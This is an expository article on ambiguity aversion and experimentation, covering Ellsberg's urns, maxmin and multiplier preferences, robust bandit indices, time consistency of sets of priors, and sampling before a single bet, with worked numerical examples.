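# Ambiguity aversion and experimentation in bandit and learning problems

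## Ambiguity, experimentation and the worst-case learner

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known probabilities over comparable bets with unknown ones. Economists call uncertainty with known probabilities risk and uncertainty with unknown probabilities ambiguity. Betting on a fair coin involves only risk, while planting a seed variety that nobody in the district has tried involves ambiguity. A farmer who dislikes ambiguity therefore has a reason to avoid the new seed, whatever its average yield.

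People can often resolve ambiguity, usually by trying the uncertain option. Ambiguity aversion may therefore keep them ignorant. A farmer who avoids a new seed because nobody knows how it grows locally will not find out. But aversion may also make people willing to give up more to learn, because they dislike not knowing. Both effects appear in the theory, and a lot depends on what the learner gives up in a trial and how long they have left to use the result.

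### Ellsberg's urns

The standard illustration comes from Ellsberg (1961). *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described choices in which many reasonable people "neither wish nor tend to conform" to the accepted axioms of rational choice. One case has two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. The first holds 50 of each colour, but the player isn't told the ratio in the second. The player picks an urn and a colour, draws a ball, and wins $100 if the colour matches.

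Most people are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, but prefer the known urn for either bet. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain both preferences. If a player thinks red has a probability below one half there, they must think black has a probability above one half, and should prefer the unknown urn when betting on black. These choices violate the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, who violated them himself when Ellsberg tested him. A minority prefer the unknown urn for both bets, which violates the axioms just as badly, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable than the majority.

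### Two models of caution

The best-known model of the majority choice drops the single probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, start from an agent with too little information to settle on one prior. The agent holds a set of priors C instead, and values an option f by

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)],

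where u is utility and E_p is the expectation under prior p. It then picks the option with the highest V. This is the maxmin agent. Suppose it thinks the chance of red in the unknown urn lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet on red is then worth 0.4 of the prize. A bet on black is also worth 0.4 of the prize, because the worst prior for that bet is the one with 0.6 red. The known urn, at 0.5, beats both. What makes the model work is that the agent looks for the worst prior afresh for each option.

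Two axioms separate this agent from an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Under the ordinary independence axiom, if an agent prefers f to g, mixing both with any third option in the same proportions does not change the ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only for mixtures with a constant option, because mixing with anything else can create a hedge. For example, a player who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back wins half the time whatever the unknown urn holds. Under their second axiom, uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either. Any preferences that satisfy both axioms and the usual requirements (transitivity, continuity and so on) must follow the maxmin formula.

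They also offer two readings of C. It may be a looser version of a Bayesian's personal belief, or it may be the set of distributions that a statistical problem leaves open. On the second reading, the rule coincides with the minimax rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950. The difference matters for experimentation because the second reading lets C be as wide as the problem allows, and a wide set can easily contain a prior under which the new option is certainly worthless.

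A maxmin agent treats every prior inside its set alike and gives no weight at all to priors outside it. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, two macroeconomists who borrowed from the engineering field of robust control, used a softer edge. Their agent has one reference model and entertains departures from it at a penalty. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, call these multiplier preferences, and Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, writes them as

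V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + θ R(p‖q) }.

Here q is the reference model and R(p‖q) is relative entropy, the average under p of the logarithm of p/q, which is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q. The number θ measures trust in q. When θ is large, departures from q are heavily penalised and the agent stays close to it; when θ is infinite, the agent maximises expected utility under q. For the unknown urn, with q at one half, a prize worth 1 and θ = 1, the agent values the bet at about 0.38, against 0.5 for the known urn, so it also prefers the known urn, as in Ellsberg's example.

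The minimisation has the closed form V(f) = −θ log E_q[exp(−u(f)/θ)]. Strzalecki points out that, as a result, a multiplier agent choosing only among ambiguous bets behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser who is more averse to risk. An observer can distinguish the two only by also seeing how they choose when bets with known odds are available, as in Ellsberg's experiment. An observer therefore cannot conclude that ambiguity was the reason from a person's refusal to try something new alone.

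### Bandit problems

The bandit problem, named after slot machines, is the standard model of experimentation. A learner chooses repeatedly among options, called arms, and sees only the payoff of the arm it chose. Sticking with the arm that looks best earns money now, but trying another may show that it is better. A learner experiments when it chooses an action partly for what it will learn, or when it pays for a signal.

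This literature often uses two measures, regret and the Gittins index. Regret is the shortfall of a learner's payoff from what the best choice would have earned. An arm's Gittins index is the sure payoff per period at which an agent is indifferent between taking that payoff and playing the arm with the right to abandon it later. A Bayesian agent holds one prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. For such an agent, the classic discounted problem with independent arms has an exact solution, which is to play the arm with the highest index. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, describes this as comparing each uncertain option "with an equivalent deterministic option". Tor Lattimore, whom the tutorial quotes, called this problem the "miraculous case", because optimal policies are intractable in more general problems.

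The index of an arm usually exceeds its expected payoff because the agent can drop the arm after bad news and keep pulling it after good news. This excess is a Bayesian agent's reason to experiment. A maxmin agent can also drop the arm, but it weighs good and bad news by their probabilities under the worst prior in its set.

### One trial and T periods

Suppose an agent chooses between two arms in each of T periods and does not discount. The safe arm pays 0.5 units of utility every period. The new arm pays 1 every period if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and one trial reveals which.

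Staying with the safe arm earns T/2. Trying the new arm in the first period earns T if it is good, because the agent then stays with it. If it is bad, the agent loses one period's pay, goes back, and ends with (T−1)/2. Relative to playing safe, then, the trial gains T/2 with probability p and loses 1/2 with probability 1−p. It pays when

p > 1/(T+1).

Delaying the trial leaves less time to benefit from it, so a learner who is going to try at all should do so in the first period.

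Now suppose a maxmin agent puts the chance that the arm is good between 0.05 and 0.45. It evaluates the trial at 0.05, where the trial looks worst. At T = 10 the threshold is 1/11, about 0.09, so the agent doesn't try the arm. At T = 20 the threshold is 1/21, just under 0.048, so the agent tries it, with a worst-case gain of only 0.025. A Bayesian at 0.25, the middle of the interval, tries the arm in both cases. A long enough horizon can overcome the maxmin agent's caution, but it must be much longer than the one the Bayesian needs.

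The index gives the same result in different units. Its finite-horizon counterpart here is pT/(1 + p(T−1)). For the Bayesian at T = 10 this is 0.77, although the arm's expected payoff in any single period is 0.25. At p = 0.05 it is 0.34 with ten periods and 0.51 with twenty, so the agent's choice changes at a horizon between the two.

If the interval includes 0, the arm is certainly bad under the worst prior, so a trial loses 0.5 and no horizon is long enough to justify it. The maxmin agent therefore never tries the arm, whatever the top of the interval, so if the arm is good, it never finds out. For example, if T is a million, an agent with the interval from 0 to 0.99 refuses a trial that could lose half a unit and could gain half a million.

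The multiplier agent replaces the set's hard edge with a penalty, but it does not always do better. Suppose its reference probability that the arm is good is 0.25. Shifting to certainty that the arm is bad carries a finite penalty of θ log(1/0.75), or about 0.29θ. Under that belief the trial loses 0.5, so if θ is below about 1.74, the penalty is too small to offset the loss and the trial is worth less than the safe arm at every horizon.

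| Agent | Chance that the new arm is good | Shortest horizon at which it tries |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.25 | 4 periods |
| Multiplier, θ = 2 | 0.25 (reference) | 8 periods |
| Maxmin | 0.05 to 0.45 | 20 periods |
| Multiplier, θ = 1 | 0.25 (reference) | never |
| Maxmin | 0 to 0.45 | never |

The values of θ mean something only next to payoffs of this size, since θ is measured in the same units as utility.

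Other rules for handling the same ignorance favor experimenting. An agent that follows optimism in the face of uncertainty judges the arm by the top of the interval, and tries it even with only two periods left. Minimax regret, which picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret, is also a worst-case rule, but it favors trying the arm because the regret from missing a good arm is T/2, while the regret from trying a bad one is only 0.5.

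### Trying, sampling and buying

In the example, the agent tries an option and receives its payoff. "Experimenting" also refers to two other activities, and results about one activity do not necessarily apply to the others.

Epstein and Ji (2019), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, study an agent who may watch a noisy signal about Ellsberg's unknown urn, at a cost per unit of time, before placing a single bet. All the learning therefore happens before any payoff arrives. In a bandit problem, as they note, payoffs and learning are intertwined, and the cost of experimenting is the payoff the agent gives up meanwhile. That cost is ambiguous when the arm is, unlike a fee for each hour of watching.

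The other is buying information outright, as when the farmer sends soil to a laboratory. Suppose the agent in the T-period example can buy a test that reveals the new arm's type before the first period. The test gains T/2 if the arm is good and nothing if it is bad. With T = 10, the maxmin agent with the interval from 0.05 to 0.45 would pay up to 0.25 for the test. The same agent, with the same beliefs and dislike of ambiguity, refuses the trial at T = 10 because the trial costs 0.475 on average under its worst prior.

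The maxmin agent would still pay little for the test. The Bayesian at 0.25 would pay up to 1.25, five times as much, and if the interval reaches 0, the maxmin agent would pay nothing for the test either. In other set-ups, a maxmin agent would even pay to avoid some information. Whether ambiguity aversion reduces experimentation may therefore depend on which of the three activities is considered.

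### Updating a set of priors

The one-trial arm has no ambiguity left after the trial, unlike most real options. A farmer's first harvest, for example, resolves much less. When ambiguity remains, the agent has to revise a whole set of priors. The obvious method is prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately and keeps the resulting set. This is simple, but it can break time consistency, the property that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best as information arrives.

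Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, show the problem with another of Ellsberg's urns, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. The agent's priors all give red a probability of 1/3, and they give blue anything from 1/6 to 1/2. One bet pays 1 on red or green, and a second pays 1 on blue or green. The agent prefers the second because its chance of winning is exactly 2/3, while the first's could be as low as 1/2.

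The agent then learns whether the ball is green. If it is, both bets win. If it is not, the agent updates each prior, and the chance of red now ranges from 2/5 to 2/3 and the chance of blue from 1/3 to 3/5. The worst case is 2/5 for the first bet and 1/3 for the second, so the agent prefers the first. Whatever it learns, then, the agent likes the first bet at least as well as the second, and it strictly prefers the first if the ball is not green. Yet it preferred the second bet beforehand, even though it knew how it would rank the bets after either message.

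Epstein and Ji explain why such reversals happen. At the start, the agent values the entire plan using a single worst prior. Later, it uses the worst updated prior at the point it has reached, and the worst updated priors at different points may come from different original priors.

An agent with maxmin preferences can avoid time inconsistency by starting with a rectangular set of priors. A set is rectangular if combining one prior's beliefs about the next piece of news with other priors' beliefs about what follows always gives a prior in the set. Epstein and Schneider prove that agents with maxmin preferences at every stage are time-consistent if and only if their set is rectangular and they update it prior by prior. Any set that isn't rectangular is contained in a smallest rectangular set, which the agent can build by working backwards from the end, using only its beliefs about each next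 step.

Enlarging the set of priors makes the agent consistent, but it also reverses Ellsberg's original choice in the urn example. In the rectangular set, the chance of green runs from 1/6 to 1/2, the chance of red given "not green" runs from 2/5 to 2/3, and any value in the first range can be paired with any value in the second. The first bet is still worth 1/2, but the second falls from 2/3 to 4/9, so the agent now prefers the first. The set also contains priors that give red a chance of 0.2, although the agent knows that a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider concede that time consistency is problematic in cases like this one. They defend it for the models common in macroeconomics and finance, where beliefs are naturally specified one step at a time. They also warn against reading the enlarged set as a list of what the agent thinks possible, because part of it is there only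 to represent backward reasoning.

Hansen and Sargent doubted that the repair was needed. Multiplier preferences are time-consistent by construction. The dispute was over closely related preferences, in which the agent considers every model within a fixed budget of relative entropy from its reference model. That set is not rectangular, and they argued that making it rectangular would add far too many models. They instead have the agent carry forward whatever part of the budget remains, so that it cannot go back and distort the probabilities of events that have already happened. They admit that this requires a kind of commitment.

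Epstein and Ji have a good argument that a theory of what a learner ought to do should require consistency. Without it, the theorist has to recommend a criterion that produces plans the agent will later want to drop, and then recommend that the agent act strategically to counter its own later choices. Consistency in their sense still allows the agent to change a plan after a real surprise.

The choice matters for bandit problems because the value of a trial depends on what the learner does afterwards. Enlarging the set of priors to make a maxmin agent time-consistent can lower the value of a plan that begins with a trial, but can never raise it. The value of a safe arm with a known payoff doesn't change, so the first trial can become less attractive relative to the safe arm, but never more.

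## Bandit models in which the agent must try the ambiguous option

More ambiguity about the new arm adds priors to a maxmin agent's set. By the same reasoning, it never makes the agent more willing to leave a safe arm for the new one, whatever the agent would learn from trying it. This establishes the direction of the effect, but not its size, when there is one ambiguous arm and one safe one. The result doesn't carry over to a choice among several ambiguous arms, because ambiguity then lowers the value of the alternatives too.

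### An index for a set of priors

In *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*, Li (2019) showed that the Gittins index extends from one prior to many. When the agent chooses between one unknown arm and a known payoff, the best plan is to play the arm until its index falls below the known payoff, and then switch. With several unknown arms, the agent plays the one with the highest index.

The incentive to try an arm falls with that arm's ambiguity and rises with the ambiguity of the others. The one-trial example can show the second effect. With ten periods to go, the maxmin agent who put the chance of a good new arm between 0.05 and 0.45 refused the trial, because the safe arm paid 0.5 per period. Suppose the safe arm is replaced with a bet that pays 1 with a chance between 0.3 and 0.7, and the odds vary from period to period so that playing it teaches nothing. The agent values ten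 periods of this old bet at 3. Trying the new arm, and going back to the old bet if the new arm is bad, is worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 9 × 0.3, or about 3.07, so the agent now tries it. A Bayesian who used the midpoint of each interval would make the same choice in both situations, because the old bet's midpoint equals the safe arm's payoff of 0.5.

Ambiguity aversion discourages experimentation when the familiar option is also the better understood one, as it usually is. But it gives a farmer whose old seed has become unpredictable an extra reason to try a new one.

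More risk can make a new arm more worth trying. Suppose a Bayesian agent has ten periods and a safe arm that pays 0.5 per period. One new arm has a 0.25 chance of paying 1 every period, another has a 0.125 chance of paying 2 every period, and each otherwise pays nothing. Both have an expected payoff of 0.25 per period, but compared with always using the safe arm, trying the first gains about 0.88 and trying the second gains 1.44, because the agent drops a bad arm after one period and keeps a good one. In a dissertation, *Models of Information Acquisition under Ambiguity*, Li finds that more risk in the unknown arm typically raises the incentive to experiment, while more ambiguity lowers it. Li suggests that ambiguity may explain why people try new technologies and products so little, though simple pessimism about new products would have the same effect.

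Li also shows that the maxmin agent's index is at most the lowest ordinary Gittins index among the priors in the set. This is because each ordinary index uses the best stopping rule for its own prior, while the maxmin agent must use one stopping rule for all the priors. Li gives an example in which the maxmin index is strictly below this bound.

A two-period arm shows how such a gap can open. The first pull pays nothing and turns on a light that is equally likely to be red or green. The second pull pays 1 or 0. Under one theory it pays 1 after red and 0 after green, and under a rival theory it does the reverse. The agent's set of priors contains both theories and every mixture of them. Under any of these priors, the two pulls together earn 1/2 on average, so the Gittins index is at least 1/4. But the agent updates prior by prior and judges each stage by its worst case. After either color,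 the worst case is the theory that predicts 0 for that color, so the agent expects nothing from the second pull and its index is 0.

No prior in the original set is that pessimistic. The enlarged rectangular set contains one, under which the arm pays 0 after either light, and the ordinary index for that prior is also 0. In this case the gap comes entirely from enlarging the set to make the agent time-consistent.

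### The cost of ambiguity in continuous time

*Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2022) quantifies the effect. Its motivating example is a doctor choosing between a conventional treatment with a known success rate and a recently discovered one that needs further study. In the model, the known arm yields r per unit of time. The new arm yields a high or low average return, here 1 or 0, plus continuous random noise of size σ. The agent assigns a single probability p to the high return, so the arm's type is risky but not ambiguous. The ambiguity is in the noise, because the agent isn't sure that it averages zero.

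The agent has multiplier preferences. The weight α on the relative-entropy penalty does the job that θ did earlier, so a small α means little trust in the reference model and strong ambiguity aversion. Pourbabaee writes the problem as a game against an imaginary opponent, which economists call nature. The agent chooses an arm, and nature then shifts the mean of the noise by h to hurt the agent, at a penalty. With discount rate δ, each unit of time on the new arm is worth

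p + σh + (α/2δ)h²,

before counting what the agent learns. Nature chooses h to make this as small as possible. Setting the derivative σ + αh/δ to zero gives h = −σδ/α. This shift takes σ²δ/α off the arm's average return, and the penalty gives half of it back. The net loss is

K = σ²δ/(2α).

K does not depend on p, so the agent treats the new arm as though using it carried a flat fee, which Pourbabaee calls the ambiguity cost.

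The value of the agent's problem at belief p then satisfies

v(p) = max { r, p − K + [p²(1−p)²/(2δσ²)] v″(p) }.

The last term is the value of information. The factor in brackets reflects how fast news moves the agent's belief, which is fastest when p is one half and when the noise is small. The factor v″(p) reflects how much such movement is worth to the agent. Where the agent plays the new arm, the solution has the form

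v(p) = p − K + c p^(1−λ) (1−p)^λ, with λ = ½(1 + √(1 + 8δσ²)).

The term with the constant c is the value of being able to go back to the safe arm.

Two conditions pin down c and the cut-off p̄, the belief below which the agent gives up on the new arm. At the cut-off the agent is indifferent, so v(p̄) = r. The value function must also leave the level r smoothly, so v′(p̄) = 0, since a kink would mean that the agent could gain by moving the cut-off. Write η for r + K. Using the first condition to eliminate c from the second gives

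(η − p̄)(λ − 1 + p̄) = p̄(1 − p̄).

The squared terms cancel, which leaves

p̄ = (λ − 1)η/(λ − η).

The number η is the cut-off for a myopic agent, who ignores the value of learning and plays the new arm only if p − K is above r. It is an upper bound on p̄, although a preprint of the paper calls it a lower bound. In the preprint's formula, λ − η is larger than λ − 1 whenever η is below 1, so p̄ is smaller than η. This is expected, because the chance to learn can only make an agent more willing to try the new arm.

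The table uses Pourbabaee's illustrative values: r = 0.2, δ = 0.9 and σ = 0.4. The last row adds an expert who reports on the new arm for free, with noise of size 0.3 and no ambiguity.

| | No ambiguity aversion | α = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity cost K | 0 | 0.51 |
| Myopic cut-off η | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Cut-off p̄ | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Cut-off with a free expert | 0.15 | 0.64 |

Ambiguity aversion raises the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.32 but doesn't end experimentation. At beliefs between 0.32 and 0.71, the ambiguity-averse agent plays the new arm at an expected loss, fee included, because of what it may learn.

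The free expert also raises the cut-off. Without the expert, the agent can learn about the new arm only by playing it, and giving it up is final because no further news arrives. With the expert, the agent can collect the safe payoff, wait for good news and come back, so it has less reason to give up safe income for information. Pourbabaee interprets this as the agent becoming more conservative, but the effect doesn't require ambiguity aversion, since the expert triples the cut-off of the agent without ambiguity aversion and only doubles the ambiguity-averse agent's. The agent doesn't necessarily learn less, because the expert keeps reporting. Pourbabaee calculates that the expert is most valuable at intermediate beliefs above p̄, where the agent would otherwise be playing the new arm on weak evidence.

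Some features of this result come from the way the model handles ambiguity. If α is below 0.09, K is above 0.8, and the agent refuses the new arm even when it is certain that the return is high. It refuses because it fears the noise, and learning about the arm's type can't reduce that fear.

Patience does help, because K is proportional to δ. If δ is a tenth as large, at 0.09, the two cut-offs become about 0.007 and 0.009, so ambiguity aversion hardly matters. This happens because a shift in the noise lowers the payoff only while it lasts but counts towards the penalty at every later date, and a patient agent gives those later dates more weight. With a hard limit instead, where nature could move h by at most κ at no penalty, the agent would lose σκ per unit of time at every discount rate.

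The cut-off p̄ is also a flawed measure of how much the agent explores, because the agent updates its belief as though the worst-case shift had really happened. At α = 0.14, it expects an average of −0.03 from a good arm and −1.03 from a bad one. If the noise in fact averages zero, a bad arm yields 0 on average, which is much closer to what the agent expects from a good arm, so its belief tends to rise while it plays. The higher cut-off makes an ambiguity-averse agent less likely to start, but once it starts, it may stay with a bad arm that a Bayesian would drop. Pourbabaee concludes that a more ambiguity-averse agent explores less, but the formula shows this only for the cut-off, not for the time spent on the arm.

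### When the arms stop being independent

An index works because the agent can evaluate each arm separately. Kim and Lim (2016), in *Robust Multiarmed Bandit Problems*, found that this can fail under ambiguity. Their agent distrusts its reference model and plans for the worst case, in which nature alters the rewards to minimise the agent's total profit. The arms are then no longer independent, even if they are independent in the reference model, and playing the arm with the highest index is no longer optimal.

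The one-trial example shows that the dependence arises because the worst case for the new arm varies with what the agent can fall back on. The multiplier agent has θ = 2, a reference probability of 0.25 that the new arm is good, and ten periods. A good arm earns 10 in all. A bad one leaves nine periods of the safe arm, worth 4.5 if the safe arm pays 0.5 per period. The worst-case distortion cuts the probability of a good arm to about 0.02. If the safe arm pays 0.8 instead, a bad trial still leaves 7.2, so a bad arm lowers the agent's payoff by less and the distorted probability is about 0.08.

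This does no harm when there is only one unknown arm, because the safe fallback never changes. But if the fallback is another unknown arm, its prospects change as the agent plays it, and so do the worst-case odds on the first arm, even though the agent isn't playing that arm.

Kim and Lim propose a robust version of the Gittins index as an approximation and derive bounds on its performance. In simulations of a web-page design problem with a misspecified model, earnings were higher and varied much less under the robust index than under the classical one. An agent whose reference model is wrong may therefore gain from caution, even when the cautious rule isn't optimal by the agent's own standard.

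Yu (2014), in *On Robust Arm-Acquiring Bandit Problems*, describes a version of the problem that keeps part of the old structure, in which the agent can also retire from all the arms for a fixed reward. Under an optimal policy, the agent abandons an arm for good once its index no longer exceeds that reward, and keeps playing as long as some arm's index does. This rule doesn't determine which of the remaining arms to play first, and the one with the largest index may be the wrong choice. Yu extends the result to problems in which new arms keep arriving.

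Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022), in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty*, discuss the same difficulty in a model by Caro and Das Gupta, where nature picks each arm's transition probabilities from a fixed set without penalty. There too, nature's choice for one arm can depend on the state of all the others, so the robust index doesn't solve the full problem. Cohen and Treetanthiploet therefore ask in what weaker sense the index rule might still be optimal, and prove that it is roughly the best rule for an agent who also receives a suitable stream of compensation, with each payment known one step ahead.

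Compensation of this kind would not affect a Bayesian's choices, but it can reverse a worst-case agent's ranking of two plans. Cohen and Treetanthiploet give an example of the following form. One plan has an expected cost between 4 and 5, and another has an expected cost between 1 and 6, independently of the first. The agent prefers the first plan, because its worst case is 5. If the agent instead receives half the combined cost of both plans, whichever it chooses, the first plan's worst net cost is (5 − 1)/2 = 2 and the second's is (6 − 4)/2 = 1, so the agent prefers the second. The index rule is therefore optimal for an agent who receives compensation that is not part of the original problem.

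Li extends Gittins's theorem, while Kim and Lim find that it breaks down. Chen and Urgun (2026), in *Schedules and Prioritization*, trace the difference to where the model puts the ambiguity. If the agent applies its worst case to each arm separately, the arms are linked only by the agent's limited time, and playing the arm with the highest index is optimal. If the ambiguity covers the whole environment, the worst case can describe all the arms jointly, which creates a further link between them. Their theorem also requires that an agent who is indifferent between two openings remain indifferent when the same continuation is added to both.

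Chen and Urgun consider separate ambiguity the natural assumption for unrelated tasks, such as a job at work and a household repair. The assumption is harder to defend for two drugs of the same type or two seeds that face the same weather. According to Cohen and Treetanthiploet, Li describes how the set of priors affects the index but does not prove indexability, the property that the agent gives up an arm in more states, and never in fewer, as the outside payoff improves.

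None of this changes the result for one ambiguous arm and a safe one. The claim that an arm's own ambiguity and its rivals' ambiguity have opposite effects is less secure. It concerns an index, and the agent does not necessarily follow an index when one worst case covers all the arms.

### Ambiguity that shrinks with experience

In Pourbabaee's model, experience never removes the ambiguity, because the average payoff reveals only the sum of the arm's return and the shift in the noise. But ambiguity aversion can reduce experimentation even when the ambiguity isn't permanent, as long as the arm is ambiguous when the agent decides whether to try it. In the one-trial example, a single trial removes all the ambiguity, yet the maxmin agent still needs a horizon of 20 periods, compared with 4 for the Bayesian.

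Most real options fall between these extremes, as does the numerical example in Cohen and Treetanthiploet. Each play of an arm costs $1 or $0, and the agent doesn't know the probability of having to pay. After every play, it forms an estimate p and a credible interval around it, a range that contains the true probability with a chosen posterior probability k. The interval narrows as results accumulate. At each future step, the agent assumes the worst probability in the interval it would have by then. A larger k gives a wider interval and a more cautious agent.

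The index γ in this example is a distorted version of p, and the agent plays the arm with the lowest γ. The agent treats an arm as better than its record when γ is below p, which favours exploration, and as worse than its record when γ is above p.

With k = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9999, the agent is almost a patient Bayesian, and γ is clearly below p for arms that look bad. With k = 0.95 and the same discount factor, pessimism dominates. At a discount factor of 0.95, k = 0.8 is enough for pessimism to dominate. More patience generally lowers γ and a wider interval raises it, so some agents are optimistic about certain arms and pessimistic about others. Once the agent has played an arm many times, γ is close to p for any value of k.

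Ambiguity aversion therefore most affects little-known arms, which are the ones the agent could learn most from trying. The interval narrows only for arms that the agent plays, so ambiguity that trials could remove may last in the arms it avoids. Whether that ambiguity can last forever depends on the set of priors.

### Maxmin agents and gloomy Bayesians

The maxmin agent in the one-trial example evaluates every trial at a probability of 0.05, the bottom of its interval. A Bayesian who believes the probability is 0.05 makes the same choice at every horizon and for every safe payoff, so an observer cannot tell which agent is which by watching them choose between these two arms. The top of the maxmin agent's interval has no effect on its choices.

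This happens when the same prior is worst for every possible plan of the agent. In Li's dissertation, such a single equivalent prior does not exist in general, but it does when the priors form a one-parameter family and certain monotonicity conditions hold, roughly that a lower chance of success is bad news at every stage. The arm with the two lights does not meet such conditions, because red is bad news under one theory and good news under the other. An agent that refuses that arm whenever the safe payoff is positive is not acting like a Bayesian with any prior from its original set.

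The maxmin agent still acts like a Bayesian with a prior from the enlarged rectangular set. In any one recursive problem, an observer can usually combine the worst cases from each stage into a single prior, and the agent's plan is also optimal for a Bayesian with that prior. If there are several arms and the worst case covers them all, this Bayesian must believe that the arms depend on one another. A Bayesian can hold such a prior, however strange, so behaviour in a single bandit problem cannot by itself prove ambiguity aversion.

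The multiplier agent differs observably from a Bayesian when the problem changes, because a Bayesian keeps the same beliefs across problems. With θ = 2 and ten periods, the multiplier agent values the trial as a Bayesian would at a probability of 0.10 when the safe arm pays 0.5, and at 0.15 when it pays 0.8. An observer who varied the safe payoff would infer a "belief" that changes with the stakes, which a Bayesian's belief should not do. This test assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility, because a multiplier agent facing only ambiguous bets is indistinguishable from a more risk-averse expected-utility maximiser.

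Pourbabaee proposes another way to measure ambiguity aversion. An observer who knows r, δ and the two possible returns can infer σ from how fast the agent's belief fluctuates, and then α from the belief at which the agent gives up the new arm. But the agent's problem is formally that of a Bayesian who pays a flat fee K to use the new arm. A training cost or a dislike of the new treatment of the same size would give the same cut-off. The method therefore recovers α only if nothing else deters the agent from using the new arm, and the observer must be able to see the agent's beliefs as well as choices.

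A better test adds the opposite bet, as Ellsberg did with his two colours. The agent chooses once between a safe payoff of 0.75 and an arm that pays 1 exactly when the original new arm is bad. The Bayesian who gave the original arm a 0.05 chance of being good gives the opposite arm a 0.95 chance of paying, and takes it. The maxmin agent, whose interval for the original arm runs from 0.05 to 0.45, values the opposite arm at its lowest possible chance of paying, 0.55, and takes the safe payoff. Experimenters who measure people's Gittins indexes need a comparison like this, because a low index for an unfamiliar arm is consistent with either agent.

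## Models in which the agent samples evidence before one decision

A farmer who can watch a neighbour's trial plot before choosing a seed learns without risking a harvest. In bandit models, more ambiguity about the new option never makes a maxmin agent more willing to leave a safe one for it. That rule doesn't carry over to learning before a decision, where more ambiguity can make the agent gather more evidence, or refuse all evidence even when it is free.

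How ambiguity affects sampling depends largely on which choice is ambiguous. If the agent can stop and collect a known payoff, ambiguity about the outcome of continuing is a reason to stop. If every decision available on stopping is also ambiguous, ambiguity may be a reason to keep sampling.

### Sampling from Ellsberg's urn

In Epstein and Ji's version of Ellsberg's experiment, the agent knows that the share of red balls in the unknown urn is either 1/2 + α or 1/2 − α, but not how likely each case is. Its priors assign probabilities from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 to the urn being mostly red, so ε measures ambiguity, and an agent with ε = 0 is a Bayesian with even odds. Before betting, the agent can watch a signal Z that drifts upwards at rate α if the urn is mostly red and downwards at rate α if it is mostly blue, with noise of size σ. Watching costs c per unit of time. The agent then makes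 a single bet, on either colour and from either the known or the unknown urn, for a prize worth 1.

The solution uses the function

l(r) = 2 log(r/(1−r)) − 1/r + 1/(1−r),

which is zero at r = 1/2 and rises without limit as r approaches 1. Let r̂ be the number that satisfies l(r̂) = 2α³/(cσ²). Epstein and Ji prove that the agent refuses to sample if ε is at least 2r̂ − 1, and bets on the known urn at once. If ε is smaller, the agent samples until Z reaches z̄ or −z̄, and then bets on the unknown urn, backing the colour that the evidence favours. The boundary is

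z̄ = (σ²/2α) [ log((1+ε)/(1−ε)) + log(r̄/(1−r̄)) ],

where r̄ satisfies l(r̄) + l((1+ε)/2) = 4α³/(cσ²). The number r̄ is the lowest probability that any of the agent's updated priors gives to the favoured colour at the moment it stops. As ε rises, r̄ falls, so the agent settles for less confidence in its worst case. But it needs stronger evidence to reach even that level, and z̄ rises. Ambiguity therefore lengthens sampling up to the cut-off and eliminates it beyond.

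The paper's numerical example has c = 0.01, σ = 1 and α = 1/8, which puts the cut-off at ε = 0.0488. An agent with ε = 0.05 refuses to sample, while an agent with ε = 0.04 samples for 0.61 units of time on average if the urn has no bias. The refusal takes very little ambiguity, since without sampling the agent with ε = 0.05 would value a bet on the unknown urn at 1/2 − αε, or 0.494, compared with 0.5 for the known urn. (The paper prints 0.4875, which is the value for α = 1/4.) Average sampling time rises by less than one per cent between ε = 0 and the cut-off.

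Both effects are larger when the agent has more to gain from learning. The table uses the same c and σ but sets α = 1/4, which moves the cut-off to about 0.36. Sampling times are again averages for an unbiased urn. The last column shows the actual gain, after costs, that an agent with that ε makes over betting on the known urn when the other urn is biased by 1/4 in either direction.

| Ambiguity ε | Mean sampling time | Value the agent puts on sampling | Actual average gain |
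|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| 0.2 | 8.5 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 8.8 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.36 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Below the cut-off, ambiguity aversion barely reduces the agent's actual payoff. The agent samples too long but picks the right colour slightly more often, 82 per cent of the time at ε = 0.3 against 79 per cent at ε = 0. Above the cut-off, it loses the whole gain from sampling. The agent's own valuation of sampling falls smoothly towards zero as ε approaches the cut-off, so an agent just below it expects almost no gain from sampling, even though it samples for longer than any other.

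Epstein and Ji attribute both effects to how the agent forecasts the signal. When the evidence so far favours red, the agent forecasts the next piece of evidence using the prior that gives most weight to blue, and when it favours blue, the agent uses the prior that gives most weight to red. Under this worst-case forecast, weak evidence tends to drift back towards zero and stronger evidence builds up more slowly than a Bayesian with even odds would expect, so the agent expects to wait a long time for a clear answer. Ambiguity also makes weak evidence useless. At ε = 0 any evidence makes the agent favour one colour in the unknown urn, but at ε = 0.3 (with α = 1/4) Z must exceed 1.24 before the agent prefers the unknown urn to the known one. The agent therefore benefits only from a long sample, and with enough ambiguity that benefit is too small to justify the cost of sampling.

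An agent that starts sampling never chooses the known urn afterwards. The agent is sure that the other urn's bias is either α or −α, so it treats a long run of inconclusive evidence as noise rather than as a sign that the bias is small. After such a run it is back where it began, when sampling was worthwhile. Epstein and Ji conjecture that an agent whose priors allowed for an unbiased urn would sometimes sample and then choose the known urn.

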